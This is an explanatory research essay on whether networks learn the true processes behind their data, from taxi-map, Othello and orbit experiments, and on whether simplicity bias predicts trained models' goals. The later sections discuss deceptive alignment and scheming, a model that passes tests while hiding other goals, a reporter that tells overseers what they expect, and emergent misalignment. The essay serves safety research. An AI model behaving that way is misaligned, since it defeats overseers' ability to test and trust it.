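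Some models of matter are closer to being independent. Edamadaka and colleagues found that models trained on text strings that describe which atoms are bonded in a molecule partly agreed with models trained on the positions of atoms in space. This agreement was stronger than the strongest reported between vision and language models. The two kinds of model have different inputs and training goals, so the structure of the molecules is a plausible cause of the agreement. But the comparison used small molecules, for which the strings contain most of the relevant information. The models trained on atomic positions are less independent of one another. Many of them learned energies from the same kind of approximate quantum calculation, so they can all learn the same error if that approximation is wrong.

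## How can one test whether a network has learned the process behind its data?

The most direct way to test whether a network has learned the process behind its data is to choose a process that people already know, such as a board game, a street map or simulated planets. Researchers can then compare the network with that known process instead of with other networks. The table lists five common kinds of test, roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

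| Test | What a pass rules out | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out data | The network only memorized its examples | It may use a shortcut that works on this distribution |
| Accuracy under changed conditions | It uses a shortcut that this change breaks | Another change may break it |
| Reading a variable from the activations | It discarded the variable | It may not use the variable |
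| Changing the variable inside the network | The variable has no effect on the output | It may not use the variable in other situations |
| Adapting the network to a new task | What it learned helps only with the old task | The adaptation itself may have taught it the variable |

### Good directions from a bad map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained Transformers on taxi rides in Manhattan. Each ride consisted of a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "southwest". The networks learned to predict the next direction without access to the map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with some variation, and a third on random walks.

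On new pairs of start and destination, 96–99% of the networks' routes were valid. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time.

Legal moves can be weak evidence that a network tracks the board, though. Suppose two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, and may choose any column that isn't full. A program that picks a column at random, with no record of the board, would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

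Vafa and colleagues therefore used a stricter test. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations should be possible after both. On a scale from 0 to 1, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 for treating such routes alike, and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50.

They also tried to draw the map that the random-walk network's routes implied. It had streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and streets that would have to pass over others. To test whether occasional mistakes could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one.

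### Detours

A driver who knows the map can find another route when a street is closed. Vafa and colleagues tested whether networks could do the same by sometimes replacing a network's chosen move with another legal one, always leaving enough moves to reach the destination. When each move had a 1% chance of replacement, the success rate of the network trained on shortest routes fell from 99% to 69%. When the chance was 10%, its success rate fell below 10%. The network trained on random walks still succeeded 97% of the time when half its moves were replaced at random, and 74% of the time when three quarters were.

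The same test revealed a difference between two networks that predicted moves in the board game Othello, one trained on championship games and the other on artificial games. They had looked about equally good on earlier tests, but the network trained on championship games failed as soon as it faced unexpected moves, while the other played almost perfectly. Expert games and shortest routes leave out many situations, so a network can predict such data well with rules that fail elsewhere.

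### Reading the Othello board

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a variable from a network's activations. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used probes on a Transformer that had learned to predict legal Othello moves. Its only input was a list of moves, without the state of the board. The researchers trained one probe for each of the 64 squares to classify that square as black, white or empty.

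According to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), these probes, which were small neural networks, were wrong 1.7% of the time on the trained network and 26.2% of the time on one with random weights. The comparison matters because a probe can learn part of the answer itself. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums, did little better than chance.

Linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict the wrong variable. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the network encodes each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", relative to the player whose turn it is. With these labels, linear probes were highly accurate by the fourth layer. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that such probes work even on a one-layer network. A probe may therefore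 fail because the researcher's labels describe the world differently from how the network encodes it.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

Othello moves determine the board, but many processes have hidden states that nobody can infer with certainty. A hidden Markov process moves at random between such states and produces symbols along the way. An observer can at best track the probability of each state.

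Suppose a machine has two states, A and B. It prints 1 with probability 90% in A and 10% in B, and after each symbol it has a 20% chance of switching states. An observer who starts at 50% for each state and sees a 1 should be 90% confident that the machine was in A. Because the machine may then switch, the probability that it is in A for the next symbol is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%.

With three states, a belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle. For some processes, the points for all possible histories form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) trained a Transformer to predict symbols from such a process. A linear projection of its final activations closely reproduced the predicted fractal. *Constrained belief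 updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes that researchers have found similar geometry in recurrent networks, which process one symbol at a time.

This match is striking because nobody gave the network the states or the probabilities. But the network represents only what can be inferred about the process from the symbols, and processes with different hidden states can produce the same symbols.

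### When recovery scores mislead

Researchers often use a single score to summarize how well a representation recovers several latent variables. *Who Guards the Guardians?* tests the common scores on artificial representations, so that the right answer is known.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each true variable with one learned number and averages the sizes of their correlations. It is meant to be high only if each learned number tracks one variable. Suppose a model has to recover the positions of a cup and a knife, c and k, but learns the mixtures 3c + 2k and 2c + 3k. If the positions are independent and equally variable, the score is 0.83. If the knife usually lies near the cup, giving c and k a correlation of 0.9, the score rises to 0.98, although the model mixes them in the same way. In the paper's experiments, mixed representations of correlated variables scored as high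 as 0.97.

MCC can also be too low. A model might encode an angle by its sine and cosine, which together determine the angle even though neither matches it perfectly. In the experiments, the score fell from about 0.85 with two learned numbers per variable to about 0.65 with ten, although the variables could still be recovered completely.

Two further errors make MCC too high:

- It counts only the variables that it manages to pair. A model that recovers one variable out of ten and drops the rest can get a perfect score.
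- It looks for the best match among many candidates, so some will match by luck. With half as many learned numbers as examples, and as many true variables as learned numbers, pure noise scored 0.83.

The second error is a danger for language models, whose layers often have thousands of units. The paper recommends reporting the score of a random representation for comparison.

Another score, DCI-D, is computed by training a predictor for each true variable and measuring whether each learned number matters for predicting only one of them. It can fall almost to zero when the learned numbers mix the variables, even if a weighted sum of those numbers would recover each variable exactly. A third, R², measures how much of the variation in the true variables a predictor can explain. It is much less easily distorted by noise or correlation, but with a linear predictor it gives the same result for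 separate variables as for linear mixtures of them.

### Changing the board and moving the taxi

Researchers can test whether a network uses a variable by changing it inside the network and watching the output. Li, Hopkins and colleagues edited the Othello network's activations to match a different board, and its predicted moves changed to fit that board. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a simpler version by Nanda and colleagues, who added the pattern for "mine" to an empty square. The network then predicted moves as if the current player had a piece there.

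In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) applied this method to the random-walk taxi network, and their results challenge the conclusion that it had no coherent map. They averaged the network's activations at each intersection to get a pattern for it. For 99.6% of intersections, they could use these patterns to identify the current intersection on new rides at least 90% of the time.

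The researchers then "teleported" the taxi. If the taxi is one move south of its destination, for example, it should go north. The researchers subtracted the pattern for its real position and added the pattern for a position one move west of the destination. If the network uses these patterns, it should now choose east. In 200 such tests, the network chose the move that suited the new position 93% of the time. It never chose that move without the edit, and chose it 8% of the time when the researchers used the patterns of random intersections instead.

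The network also represents how intersections connect. When the researchers inserted the pattern for an intersection and gave the network a move, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew the most for 76.6% of streets.

The network's routes implied an impossible map because they contained errors, most of which Beckmann and colleagues trace to the network losing track of its position. It stores 4,516 intersection patterns in a space where 244 dimensions contain 90% of the variation, so the patterns overlap. On long rides far from the destination, which were very rare in training, the signal for the true position weakens and the pattern for another intersection can take over. The network had the right intersection at the end of both routes in all 146 pairs they inspected, including the 94 that failed the test of continuations, where the errors came later in the ride.

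Keeping the signal for the true position strong reduced errors but did not eliminate them. The share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the success rate with frequent detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Vafa and colleagues say that a model has recovered the world only if it allows exactly the sequences that the world allows, so any error in its routes counts against it, whatever the cause. Beckmann and colleagues treat having a map and knowing one's place on it as separate abilities. Their defence also applies only to networks trained on random walks. In the network trained on shortest routes, they could identify just 12.7% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy.

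The training objective also matters. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict their own next internal state as well as the next symbol. Beckmann and colleagues compared two networks of the same size trained on random walks. A probe recovered 94.8% of street connections from the one that also predicted its next internal state and 81.9% from the ordinary one. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several directions at once also helps networks trained on shortest routes treat equivalent routes alike.

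Even a successful intervention doesn't prove that a network represents the right variable. On the control panel's training data, a probe would read the switch's state perfectly from a hidden unit that copies the pilot light, and changing that unit would change the network's answer.

### From orbits to forces

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict the planets' positions. Isaac Newton's laws of motion and gravity explained the ellipses and also applied to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned the laws behind them. They gave a trained network a little data from a new task and examined how it filled in the rest. If the network has learned Newton's laws, it should generalize in a way that is consistent with them.

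A Transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems predicted planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. It was then trained further to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, using the true force at 1% of the points. Its force predictions at the other points were poor.

In a larger test, they trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, then had a program search for a formula that matched its answers. Newton's law is

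F ∝ m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't involve the distance at all. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was possible.

They found a similar problem in Othello. They gave each board a random label, trained networks on 100 examples and checked whether different move orders that lead to the same board got the same answer. A Transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 on this test, where 1 is perfect, and one with no earlier training scored 0.71. When they trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often produced the wrong board, but one with exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The network had kept the distinctions that mattered for predicting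 moves and lost some of the others.

But what the Transformer learned from training on Othello did help with other new tasks, even if it wasn't a complete record of the board. After further training to identify which player had more pieces, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights.

The researchers also gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a planet's position at 450 times and the strength of the force at ten of those times, without saying that the ten values were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other times were poor. The test covered only five solar systems and used models from 2025, so it is weak evidence about the best current models.

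### Did the test destroy what it was looking for?

Adapting a network means changing its weights, which may erase the knowledge that researchers want to measure. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment and compared several ways of extracting the force. They tested each on 50 sets of orbits outside the training conditions:

| Method | Correlation with the true force |
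|---|---|
| Linear probe on the planets' raw positions | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 |
| Retraining the last layer | 0.65 |
| Retraining the whole network | 0.05 |

Retraining weakened the network's encoding of speed and distance. The researchers blame the narrow retraining data, in which every star had the same mass.

Retraining can also make a network seem to have learned more from its original training than it did. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had learned to forecast a simulated supernova poorly. Linear probes for the supernova's energy reached a correlation of about 0.2 at most, while retraining the whole network raised it to 0.71. The retraining had evidently taught the network something it hadn't learned from forecasting.

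This is a serious objection to using adaptation to test what a network contains, but it doesn't fully answer Vafa and colleagues, who wanted to know how the network generalizes when adapted to new tasks. A probe can find the force in a network even if the network never uses it.

### Kepler's model or Newton's?

The orbit network may have learned a different but accurate description of the same motion. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) first looked for simpler reasons for its failure. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with no indication that neighbouring symbols stood for neighbouring places. It learned only a rough map of space, which makes distances hard to calculate. Liu and colleagues therefore trained new networks on the coordinates themselves, adding noise so that the networks would learn to tolerate their own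 small errors.

They then varied how many past positions a network could see. Under Newton's laws, the last two positions are enough to calculate the next one if the time between them is short. With more positions, a network can also fit an ellipse and continue along it.

| Past positions available | Force, R² of best linear probe | Shape of the ellipse, R² of best linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
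| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The networks given long histories had apparently learned Kepler's model, and those given two positions had learned Newton's. This suggests another interpretation of Internò and colleagues' result, because a probe can recover the force fairly well from a network that mainly represents ellipses.

The networks with long histories also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accurate prediction therefore didn't favor the force law, and the researchers had to induce it by showing the networks only the recent past. For a single planet and a fixed star, the ellipse and the force law are both true descriptions of the motion. Liu and colleagues suspect that only a Newtonian network would work in situations very different from its training data, but they didn't test this.

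Adding physical structure to the training has helped only partly. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict a planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along its orbit, as well as its position. Over five training runs, this reduced the average squared error of long forecasts from 0.86 to 0.14. They gave another network positions relative to the star and trained it to predict how its own representation of the planet would change. After adaptation to a few known forces, the force directions it predicted scored 0.54 on average, compared with 0.34 for an ordinary network, on a scale where 1 means every direction is correct. The 0.54 came from a single pretraining run.

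## Can simplicity bias predict the goals of a trained model?

Simplicity bias can't yet predict a trained model's goals. Good behaviour in training can fit several goals, just as a planet's positions fit both an ellipse and a force law. Any prediction depends on how hard each goal is for that particular model to learn, which researchers have only begun to measure. Some researchers argue that simplicity bias would favour models that behave well for ulterior reasons.

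### Good behaviour with different goals

In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger compares three models that all understand what their developers want and do it throughout training. The first has the developers' goal built in. The second has a pointer to that goal, such as "do whatever this person asks". The third has an unrelated long-term goal, such as collecting stamps, and behaves well only because training would otherwise change it before it could collect them. Hubinger calls this deceptive alignment, and others call it scheming.

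In the control panel example, testing a network with a burnt-out bulb would show which rule it had learned. A scheming model might recognize such a test and pass it, so more varied training data may not help. Hubinger therefore looks to inductive bias to predict a model's goals.

One of his arguments is a counting argument, which *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) defines as reasoning that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. He argues that almost any long-term goal could lead a model to scheme, while few goals would lead it to behave well as an end in itself.

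His other argument concerns simplicity. Suppose a model consists of knowledge about the world, a planning procedure and a goal. All three models need roughly the same knowledge and procedure, so they differ mainly in their goals. The first model's goal has to specify everything the developers want, but the third model's goal can be as simple as "stamps".

The two arguments can amount to the same thing. Suppose 20 bits describe a model's goal, and exactly one 20-bit string means "be helpful". Strings that start with a certain 10 bits mean "pursue the following long-term goal", and any 10 bits after those name a goal. That makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 scheming strings and one helpful string. We could also say that scheming takes only 10 bits to specify, because the other 10 can be anything. Either way, if all 20-bit strings are equally likely, scheming is 1,024 times as likely as helpfulness.

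Hubinger describes developers as some number of "bits underwater". He thinks they could probably make up 10 bits, but 10,000 might require a fundamentally different way of training. He doesn't know which figure is closer.

A preference for fast computation would work against scheming, because a scheming model has to do extra reasoning each time to conclude that it should behave well. Hubinger doubts that developers can rely on this. In double descent, error on new data peaks at the smallest models that can fit the training data, and he takes this as a sign that selecting for speed makes models generalize badly.

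### How much would a few bits matter?

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, estimates a 25% chance that standard training methods would produce a schemer, given a model that is somewhat better than human, has coherent goals and understands its situation. But he gives little weight to the argument that simplicity bias favors schemers, because the savings from a simpler goal may be tiny.

He considers a model with a trillion weights. If at most 1% of them represent 10,000 concepts as complex as "honesty", each concept takes at most a million weights on average. A scheming model wouldn't save those weights, because it needs the concept of honesty to act honestly. It saves only on the weights that turn a concept into a goal. With 2⁵⁰ concepts, a 50-bit label can pick out any one of them. At one weight per bit, a simpler goal saves at most about 50 weights, or one twenty-billionth of the total.

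Deciding to behave well takes extra reasoning. If it takes 10 of the 10,000 steps available for each input, it uses 0.1% of the model's computation. Carlsmith guesses that this outweighs the savings, though his figures are only illustrative.

Whether 50 bits is small depends on how simplicity influences training. If a simpler goal helps only by freeing weights for other uses, saving 50 weights hardly matters. But if each extra bit halves a goal's probability, much as in the prior over functions of small networks, 50 extra bits make a goal about 10¹⁵ times less likely. Carlsmith distinguishes these two roles and finds the first more convincing. The prior measured in small networks doesn't show which role simplicity plays here, because it applies to whole functions, not to goals inside a much larger model.

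He also argues that a strong preference for simple goals would have implausible results. If "maximize hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, training should produce models that pursue hydrogen even if every training task was about gold coins. Training might make gold coins a simpler goal for the model, but it would then also make the developers' intended goal simpler.

Counting arguments have a similar weakness. Even if there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every other goal, 100 training steps that each halved the possibilities would overcome the difference. And if Bob likes Mexican food best, counting the Chinese restaurants in town does little to predict where he will eat. Carlsmith therefore relies on a "hazy" counting argument. He argues that a model could become a schemer in many ways, so we should take the possibility seriously unless someone can explain why training would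 avoid it.

### Would the same counting predict overfitting?

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that such reasoning would also predict that networks always overfit. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit the training data is

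19,999^(100,000,000 − 992).

Almost none of these functions get even half of the other problems right, yet trained networks do generalize.

Networks can also represent the bad functions. In an experiment that Belrose and Pope describe, researchers trained networks to fit their training data but fail on other data. These networks were less than 53% accurate on test data, where guessing gives 50%. Networks trained in the ordinary way reached 98.5% accuracy, even though their weights passed close to those of the bad networks during training.

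Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to outcomes when we have no reason to favour any. The result depends on how we divide up the outcomes. For example, someone could give any event a 50% chance because it either happens or doesn't. They put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Hubinger and others answered that a sound argument has to weight the possibilities. For example, counting a network's parameter settings instead of functions predicts generalization, because the resulting prior over functions favours simple ones. In a comment on the essay, Steven Byrnes added that counting and simplicity are equivalent, for the reason the 20-bit example shows. Another commenter asked what counting still adds once simplicity determines the weighting.

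The overfitting example refutes counting without weights. But it doesn't show that training avoids scheming, because a scheming model isn't overfitted. It does well on new data from the training distribution, and its goal stays the same when conditions change.

Belrose and Pope also parody the simplicity argument by reasoning that a preference for simplicity should favour overfitting, because an overfitted network could do something very simple outside its training data, such as always giving the same answer. This comparison fails for description length, because the overfitted network has to store a list of its training problems and a scheming model does not. A program that adds correctly on the 992 training problems and answers 0 otherwise needs about 18,000 bits to record which problems those are.

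They also have more direct evidence. Networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a scheming model would have to change its behaviour abruptly when it noticed a subtle sign that it could escape. This is a reasonable point, but capable models already have to respond to small changes, such as the addition of the word "not" to an instruction.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that networks have a separate place for a goal. They see a goal as a pattern in behaviour, produced by many habits that apply in different situations. If so, it may make no sense to compare the lengths of two goals while keeping the rest of the model fixed.

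### An honest answer or an expected one?

A related worry concerns honesty. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show. Another, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer.

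Two reporters would fit this training equally well. The "direct translator" reports what the predictor's internal state implies about the diamond. The "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would believe. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a false picture in front of the camera, the direct translator reports the theft if the predictor represents it correctly, but the human simulator still answers that the diamond is safe. If people made mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator would fit those answers better than the direct translator.

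The direct translator might seem simpler, because the human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. But the length of the human simulator doesn't depend on the predictor, while the translator's does. Here are some invented lengths:

| How the predictor represents the room | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| As familiar objects | **100,000 bits** | 1 million bits |
| As atoms | 10 million bits | **1 million bits** |

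A preference for the shorter reporter would lead to the honest one in the first case and the misleading one in the second. The truth about the diamond is the same in both cases, but the language, which here is the predictor's own set of concepts, is different.

Christiano and colleagues also considered penalizing computation. They found this more promising because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. The penalty could still fail if the predictor is very large and human reasoning is easy to imitate. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. A human simulator could defeat this by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities that fit the video.

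These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works no matter how the predictor represents the world, so a single plausible failure counted against a proposal. Christiano and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training usually produces human simulators.

### Goals learned in games

The first experiments on learned goals used small game-playing agents. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which it avoids obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and generally ignored it.

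"Go right" and "get the coin" had earned the same reward in training, and the agent learned to go right, which was apparently the easier rule. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the result. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment, an agent trained with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level.

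This supports weighting rules by simplicity over just counting them. Many strange rules would have fit the altered training levels, but the agents learned the intended one. A few exceptions aren't always enough to teach the intended rule, though. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese placed within a region around the top right corner. The agents kept heading for the corner unless that region was quite large.

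In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape much as image networks do.

The CoinRun agent also had no single goal. Its actor, which chooses moves, had learned to go right, while its critic, which estimates future reward, had learned to assign high value to a location. This fits the view that a network needn't store its goal in a separate place. However, none of these agents could have schemed, because they had no representation of being in training.

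### Broad and narrow misalignment

Language models offer a better test, because they already have many human concepts before fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, usually on a narrower set of examples. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course.

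The training examples fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "be harmful". *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that experts had not expected models to become broadly harmful when surveyed before this result was published. The paper reproduced the result in models with only half a billion weights. Models trained on its new data sets gave coherent answers 99% of the time, up from 67%.

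In one version, a single rank-1 adapter was enough to produce the broad change. It changes a grid of weights by multiplying two lists of numbers, so a 5,000 by 5,000 grid needs 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues used these adapters on nine layers of a model with 14 billion weights. The broad change can therefore have a short description relative to the original model, though this alone doesn't show that a narrow change would need a longer one.

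A 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues compared the broad and narrow solutions. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), the study's measures of efficiency and stability showed that the broad solution was much easier to reach.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for a narrower solution by changing how the size of the training steps varied over time while fine-tuning a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports 29 of these schedules. None produced a model that fit the advice as well as another but gave meaningfully less harmful answers to other questions. This supports the idea that training favours the broad solution, but they tried only one combination of model and data, and no schedule directly rewarded narrowness.

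Some of the effect may come from forgetting earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from a public website. Even the most upvoted answers produced some broad misalignment, although the most downvoted ones produced more.

The original model seems to matter a great deal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a few directions in a model's activations that relate to the character its answers convey and that exist before fine-tuning. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. If a model already has a harmful character available, becoming harmful in general may be a simpler change than becoming harmful only about money.

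Researchers can also change how broadly a model generalizes from its training. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model under instructions that gave it a character, such as "Playful Mentor" or "Competitor". In some runs, the researchers first used 8,000 web passages to train the model to respond under that instruction as it would by default, then trained it to exploit flaws in how tasks were scored. The first step reduced their measure of how narrowly the behaviour generalized. The measure fell from 18.5 points to −0.1 for the mentor, and from 34.6 to 2.0 for the competitor. The later training was the same, so what the model had learned beforehand changed which generalization it favoured.

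### What would someone have to measure?

These experiments show why it matters in practice that simplicity depends on the description language. For a language model, that language includes the concepts and characters it has already learned, and further training can change it. A goal that takes few words in English, or few lines in Python, may be simple for one model and complex for another. The invariance theorem is too loose to settle differences as small as 50 bits. Belrose would be "shocked" if networks' preference for simple functions had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity.

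Calling a goal simple because training tends to produce it would be circular. A useful prediction needs a measure of simplicity that researchers can apply before they know the result. They could take one pretrained model and find the smallest weight change that produces each candidate goal, with training performance held equal across goals. They could also measure how many examples each goal takes to learn and how well it withstands small random changes to the weights. A separate measurement would show how much a given difference in measured simplicity changes the odds that training produces one goal rather than another.

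The measure would then have to predict the outcome of new training runs, as rule lengths did in the coloured-digit experiment. That outcome is hard to measure. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* found that lengthening the test questions substantially changed the measured rate of misalignment. The problem is worse for scheming, because a scheming model and an honest one give the same answers in training. Researchers would first need models in which they had planted hidden goals, to check whether their methods could tell scheming models from honest ones.
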